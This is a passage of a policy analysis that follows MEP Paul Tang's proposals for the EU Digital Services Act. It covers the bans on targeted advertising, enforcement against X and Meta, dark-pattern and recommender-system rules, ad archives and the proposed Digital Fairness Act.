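The advertising industry was relieved. IAB Europe (2022) praised the institutions for keeping to much of the Commission's original vision, which had contained no advertising ban. The trade association had feared that "broad restrictions on the use of data for advertising" would put the same data under two competing sets of enforcers, and thought the final text mostly avoided this. Trade associations have reasons to be polite about a finished law, but the statement suggests that the industry expected to keep its business model.

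EDRi had campaigned for a ban and called the result "first timid steps". In *EU negotiators approve good DSA, but more work is needed*, it complained that the ban on using sensitive data would not affect most ad networks on ordinary websites or the companies that collect data for them. If Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the law correctly, that was too pessimistic. EDRi's head of policy, Diego Naranjo, still thought the compromise reflected what was possible with the existing majorities, and he was proud that a ban on surveillance ads had entered the mainstream debate.

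Breyer, who had negotiated for the civil liberties committee, said that platforms would no longer be able to aim surveillance advertising at minors, but that the ban on using sensitive data "was heavily watered down". The removal of the words "reveal or infer" supports that criticism. The court rulings of 2022 and 2023 have since restored some of what was lost by treating data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive, but the ban still covers only advertising based on profiling.

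Duivenvoorde and Goanta make a more basic objection: ordinary data can also reveal a person's weaknesses. They imagine an online casino that targets men aged 25 to 34 who like competitive games and have friends who gamble. These facts are not necessarily sensitive data, but together they may identify people prone to gambling addiction. Article 26(3) does not stop the casino. Consumer law might, case by case, though they doubt its effectiveness. They value Article 26(3) mainly as a protection against discrimination, such as excluding people from an ad because of their ethnicity.

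The casino example is a strong argument for the wider ban, because a law that lists forbidden kinds of data will miss harmful combinations of permitted ones. Tang's approach would have stopped the casino from using any of this information, but it would also have stopped the ad for running socks.

### Tang's verdict and later efforts

Tang was more enthusiastic than EDRi or Breyer. In *Akkoord op DSA na 20 jaar eindelijk nieuwe wetgeving over online veiligheid*, his statement on the day of the deal, he called the agreement "historic". He said of personalised ads that chase people around the internet, "We are now going to put a stop to that". The law did not stop such ads for most adults. The statement mentions neither the failure of the full ban nor the limits of the two bans that passed.

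Tang's public assessment became warmer between January and April 2022, even though the text became weaker. When his coalition tabled the full ban, he had wanted to "bring an end to personal data driven advertising". After the plenary vote in January, he thanked campaigners for a powerful result but added, in a message published by People vs Big Tech, "We are not there yet". Politicians often sound warmer on the day of a deal, so his April statement is weak evidence of what he thought of Articles 26 and 28. He does not seem to have published a fuller assessment, in Dutch or English, between then and the law's adoption in October.

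In July 2023, ten MEPs tried to go further by asking the Commission for a moratorium on online tracking, following the Court of Justice's ruling on Meta. IAPP's *Group of MEPs want European Commission to ban online tracking* (2023) does not name the ten, and it is unclear whether Tang was among them.

On 20 November 2023, on Tang's initiative, MEPs from the Social Democrats, the Greens and Renew Europe asked the Commission how it would assess the targeting of political decision-makers through online advertising. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a supporter of his coalition, had just published two reports on foreign countries' use of data from real-time ad auctions, according to Agence Europe's *Targeted advertising, MEPs question Commission on possible measures to protect data*. Tang had earlier argued that targeted advertising harmed consumers and newspapers. He was now making a security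 argument, which might appeal to MEPs who had opposed a ban. However, parliamentary questions only oblige the Commission to answer.

The 2024 regulation on political advertising restored part of what Parliament had lost. It bars tracking walls for political ads and lets people refuse personalised political ads through their browser settings. Microtargeting with consent stays legal, which Breyer criticised in *Political advertising*. He argued that campaigns usually select people by interests and other correlations rather than recorded political opinions, and that the DSA permits this. On the broad reading of Article 26(3), some of this targeting would be illegal on platforms, because interests can reveal political opinions. Breyer negotiated the regulation for the civil liberties committee, and there is no sign that Tang had a leading role in it.

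### Enforcement up to late 2026

The largest companies had begun to limit ad targeting before the bans applied. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would remove detailed targeting options related to health, ethnicity, politics, religion and sexual orientation, and Google made a similar decision that year. The debate in Brussels may have contributed to these decisions, but the law did not directly cause them.

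LinkedIn is a better example of the law at work. In 2024 several organisations complained to the Commission that one of LinkedIn's tools let advertisers indirectly target people using sensitive data. The Commission formally asked the company for information, and LinkedIn withdrew the option in June. There was no ruling on when indirect targeting becomes illegal.

Guidance has not settled the matter either. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR interact. They cover Article 26, and Zard, Goga and colleagues sent detailed comments on that part. But the EDPB (2025) acknowledges that interpreting the DSA is up to the DSA's own authorities and the EU courts.

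In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues (2026) audited advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok. They object that the definition of an advertisement leaves influencers' paid partnerships and brands' own promotional content out of Article 28(2), although both serve the same commercial purpose as formal ads. They want the ban to cover both. Tang's full ban might have left the same gap, since it was also written for ads.

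The most important test of Article 26(3) so far concerns X, formerly Twitter. On 14 July 2025 nine organisations, among them EDRi, filed a complaint with the Commission and national authorities, as EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025) reports. It relied on research by one of the nine, AI Forensics, in the public archive of ads that X has to keep. Stieffatre, in *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation*, describes three of the campaigns:

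- Shein targeted users who had interacted with keywords linked to French politics.
- TotalEnergies excluded users who had used keywords linked to ecologist politicians.
- McDonald's excluded users who had used keywords linked to its trade union, to antidepressants or to suicide.

AI Forensics also found that Brussels Signal, a media company, had targeted users who engaged with keywords about far-right parties, according to CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025).

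Two of these companies used the keywords to exclude people from their ads. That should make no difference, because the data still determined who saw the ads. X has a better defence, which is that it could argue it did no profiling because it merely matched keywords and evaluated nobody. The complainants could reply that selecting people by words such as "antidepressants" means assuming something about them. A decision would show how much the reference to profiling weakened the ban.

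No such decision appears to have followed by late 2026. In December 2025 the Commission found for the first time that a company, X, had broken the DSA. But eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists breaches of other articles, on deceptive design, researchers' access to data and the ad archive, which lacked key information about ads and who paid for them. The investigation that the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns X's chatbot and its recommendations, not the targeting of ads.

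## Rules on manipulative design, recommender systems and ad disclosure

Besides targeted advertising, Tang's amendments to the DSA covered designs that push people towards the choice a company prefers, systems that rank posts, and what platforms must disclose about each ad. Parltrack lists the amendments under his name but does not show who else signed them. The Act has rules on all three subjects, but most are weaker than the ones he proposed.

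### Manipulative design

A typical dark pattern is a pop-up with a large "accept" button and the option to refuse hidden two screens later. Tang's internal market amendment 1132 would have prohibited hosting services from using their interfaces to distort or impair consumers' ability to make an informed decision. The adopted Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, prohibits online platforms from using design to deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

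The two bans are similar but differ in scope. The amendment covered hosting services such as cloud storage and web hosting, which Article 25 does not cover. But Article 25 protects every user of a platform, including business users such as shopkeepers, while the amendment protected only consumers.

A more important difference is that Article 25(2) exempts practices covered by the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU law against misleading or pressuring consumers. Those laws already had their own authorities, and without the exemption two regulators could have judged the same interface and disagreed. Under Recital 67, Article 25 therefore supplements the older laws. This makes sense if authorities enforce those laws well, but poor enforcement was one of the reasons for seeking new rules.

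The exception matters most for cookie banners. A banner asks for consent to use personal data, so the GDPR covers it. If a social network makes refusing harder than accepting, the DSA's ban does not apply, and users have to rely on a data protection authority. Article 25 does not cover a news site's banner in any case, because the site is not an online platform. Sas (2025), in *The Digital Service Act (DSA)*, warned that these limits might disappoint people who expected the Act to bring order to interface design.

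In January 2022 Parliament voted for a stricter text, which required that refusing consent be no more difficult or time-consuming than giving it. It would also have barred services from making one consent option more prominent than another, and from asking again after a refusal. These rules would have applied directly to many cookie banners. The final Act mentions prominence and repeated requests only as subjects on which the Commission may issue guidelines, and the exception for the GDPR applies to those too.

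This was a real loss for opponents of targeted advertising. NPO's experience with cookies suggests that a strict rule on how companies ask for consent could have greatly reduced tracking without banning it.

Article 25 still covers deception unrelated to consent. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €45 million for its blue checkmark, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. Anyone can buy the checkmark, which labels an account "verified", without X meaningfully checking who they are. The Commission concluded that this deceives users about whether an account is authentic, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

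X reportedly proposed changes to the checkmark within the Commission's deadline, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*. It also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case, and that the Commission said it would defend the fine.

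### Recommender systems

Tang made his first proposal on recommender systems on 27 May 2020, when he tabled an amendment asking the Commission to make digital services show content in chronological order by default. He argued that users could not see how algorithms ordered their feeds, and that this took away their control and encouraged echo chambers.

His 2021 amendments were more detailed. One would have required very large platforms to disclose a recommender system's criteria, how it weighs them, what goals the company has optimised it for, and what role users' behaviour plays. Another would have required the default setting to work without profiling. The default no longer had to be chronological, so a platform could, for instance, have ranked videos by their popularity in a country.

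Article 27 of the Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It does not require them to disclose what the systems are designed to achieve, so a video app can list "videos you have watched" as a criterion without revealing that its system aims to maximise viewing time. Tang objected to platforms holding people's attention for as long as possible, so he would probably have considered that aim the most useful thing to know.

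Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. Tang deserves little credit for this requirement, because it was already in the Commission's original proposal. He added that this option should be the default, but the final law did not include that change.

Suppose Sanne opens a video app. The DSA allows the app to start with a feed based on profiling, so the first video is about marathon training because she watched several like it last week. To get a feed without profiling, she has to know it exists, find the setting and change it. Under Tang's amendment, the app would start with, say, the latest videos from accounts she follows, and she would have to switch personalisation on.

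Sanne can choose between the same two feeds under both rules, but many people never change a setting. If only 10% of users did, 90% would see a profiled feed under the DSA, compared with 10% under Tang's rule. A platform that earns more from the profiled feed also has reason to hide the switch under the DSA, but would want users to find it under Tang's rule.

There are good arguments against an unprofiled default. Many people like personalised feeds, and some use a video app mainly to discover things they would not have searched for. A new user who follows nobody would see nothing in a feed limited to followed accounts. Chronological order favours accounts that post most often, and ranking by popularity favours those that are already well known. Platforms might also keep urging users to turn on personalisation, which could become as tiresome as cookie banners.

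It is also unclear whether such a default would reduce the harms Tang had in mind. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the apps, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political views did not become measurably less polarised. This supports Tang's point about attention but not his point about echo chambers. The stronger reason for his default is that people should decide for themselves whether a company profiles them.

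Tang also wanted users to be able to choose a recommender system from another company. A user could have stayed on Instagram and let a public broadcaster's system rank the posts. The platform could have blocked an outside provider only temporarily, in cases of demonstrable abuse or an urgent technical problem such as a security flaw.

Related amendments would have made very large platforms interoperable, so people on different services could exchange information. The economic affairs version set a deadline of 31 December 2023. According to a recital, consumers accept unfavourable terms because they are locked in. This is plausible for a social network, since leaving usually means losing contact with people who stay. The DSA includes neither proposal. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to open up their messaging services to competitors, but not their social networks.

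### The Dutch case against Meta

The problem with relying on an optional feed without profiling soon became clear on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered such feeds, but they were hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users moved around in them or reopened them. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom took Meta to court.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible and to stop resetting users' choices, DLA Piper (2025) reports. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found a breach of Article 27. KienhuisLegal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta* explains that the court also considered the automatic reset a dark pattern prohibited by Article 25. The setting concerns profiling, so the court apparently did not think the exception for the GDPR covers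 every design choice involving personal data.

The court had given Meta two weeks to comply, but it obtained a postponement, according to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). Since 1 January 2026, Dutch users have been able to switch permanently to a feed without profiling, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. Meta dropped most of its appeal, and on 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal again ruled for Bits of Freedom (Bits of Freedom, 2026). The maximum penalty for non-compliance rose from €5 million to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

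The case shows that a small organisation can enforce the DSA without waiting for the Commission. But the proceedings were preliminary, and Meta changed its apps only for Dutch users, who still have to switch profiling off themselves.

### Ad disclosure

Tang thought that disclosure alone would leave the platforms' revenue model intact, but he still tried to strengthen the disclosure rules. Article 26(1) requires online platforms to label every ad and give users some information about it. Article 39 requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads, searchable by several criteria at once. The table compares these rules with his amendments.

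| Subject | Tang's amendments | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the ad | The advertiser and whoever finances the ad, directly or indirectly | The advertiser and, if different, whoever paid |
| Why the user sees it | Specific targeting criteria and the categories of data used | The main criteria and, where possible, how to change them |
| Price | What the advertiser paid and, in the archive, what the platform earned | No duty to disclose |
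| Groups excluded from seeing the ad | In the archive | In the archive |
| How long the archive keeps an ad | Five years after its last appearance | One year after its last appearance |

The Commission's proposal did not require disclosure of who paid for an ad or of the criteria used to exclude people from seeing it. The Act moved towards Tang's position on both, though other members may have asked for the same changes. The exclusion criteria have already proved useful, because AI Forensics' findings about McDonald's ads on X relied on this kind of information. Such disclosure helps outsiders check whether platforms respect the ban on using sensitive data.

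Without prices, the archive can show that two campaigns reached similar numbers of people, but not that one cost ten times as much. Advertisers would probably have objected to disclosing prices, because competitors could have worked out their budgets.

The shorter storage period makes it harder to compare campaigns over time. If a platform last showed an ad before the European election of June 2024, it could delete the ad a year later. Under Tang's rule, it would have had to keep the ad until June 2029, when the next election is due.

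Tang also proposed a wider definition of advertising that included messages promoted for "direct or indirect remuneration". It might have covered some influencers' paid posts that the Act's definition leaves out, if a court considered the platform to be indirectly paid for showing them.

X's ad archive accounted for €35 million of its €120 million fine. Pingen's (2026) *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* describes the archive as insufficiently transparent and unreliable. On the day it fined X, the Commission also accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve TikTok's ad archive.

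On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to add information about ads, better search features and access through a programming interface. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X has to take into account.

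Naming the advertiser also achieves little if the name is false. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough against scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The case concerns Meta's duty to assess and reduce risks, not Articles 26 and 39. But *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests verifying advertisers' identities as one remedy, which would also make the disclosed names more reliable.

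### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Its Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces in wording close to the DSA's, but would apply to every business that deals with consumers online. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) concludes that this closes the gap the DSA deliberately left.

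That is largely true for consumer law, but less certain for cookie banners. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that the proposal includes a blacklist of ten practices, among them repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Many cookie banners fit that description. The new law could apply to them if asking for consent to tracking counts as a commercial practice, but legislators would still have to clarify how the law relates to the GDPR.

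The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objects that the proposal overlaps with existing rules (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi agrees that the law often prohibits such designs already. She supports the blacklist because regulators must now prove case by case that a design is unfair, and this has not stopped the practices from spreading. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to extend the digital part of the blacklist and want that power to cover offline practices too (2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

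The proposal would also extend the DSA's two advertising bans to businesses other than online platforms, which would largely settle the dispute about ad networks on news sites. But the Commission left out a broader ban on ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, although its own impact assessment had favoured one. An online casino could probably still use ordinary data to find people prone to gambling.

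The question of defaults has also come up again. In July 2026 the Commission demanded that Meta remove addictive features from Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). The new proposal mostly requires an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered switching them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because of the effect on business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This figure excludes everyone who opposed EU action, so it does not show what most users want.

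The Commission's proposal remains far from becoming law in December 2026. It would apply twelve months after entering into force. If Parliament and the Council take as long to negotiate it as they took on the DSA, it would start to apply in late 2029.
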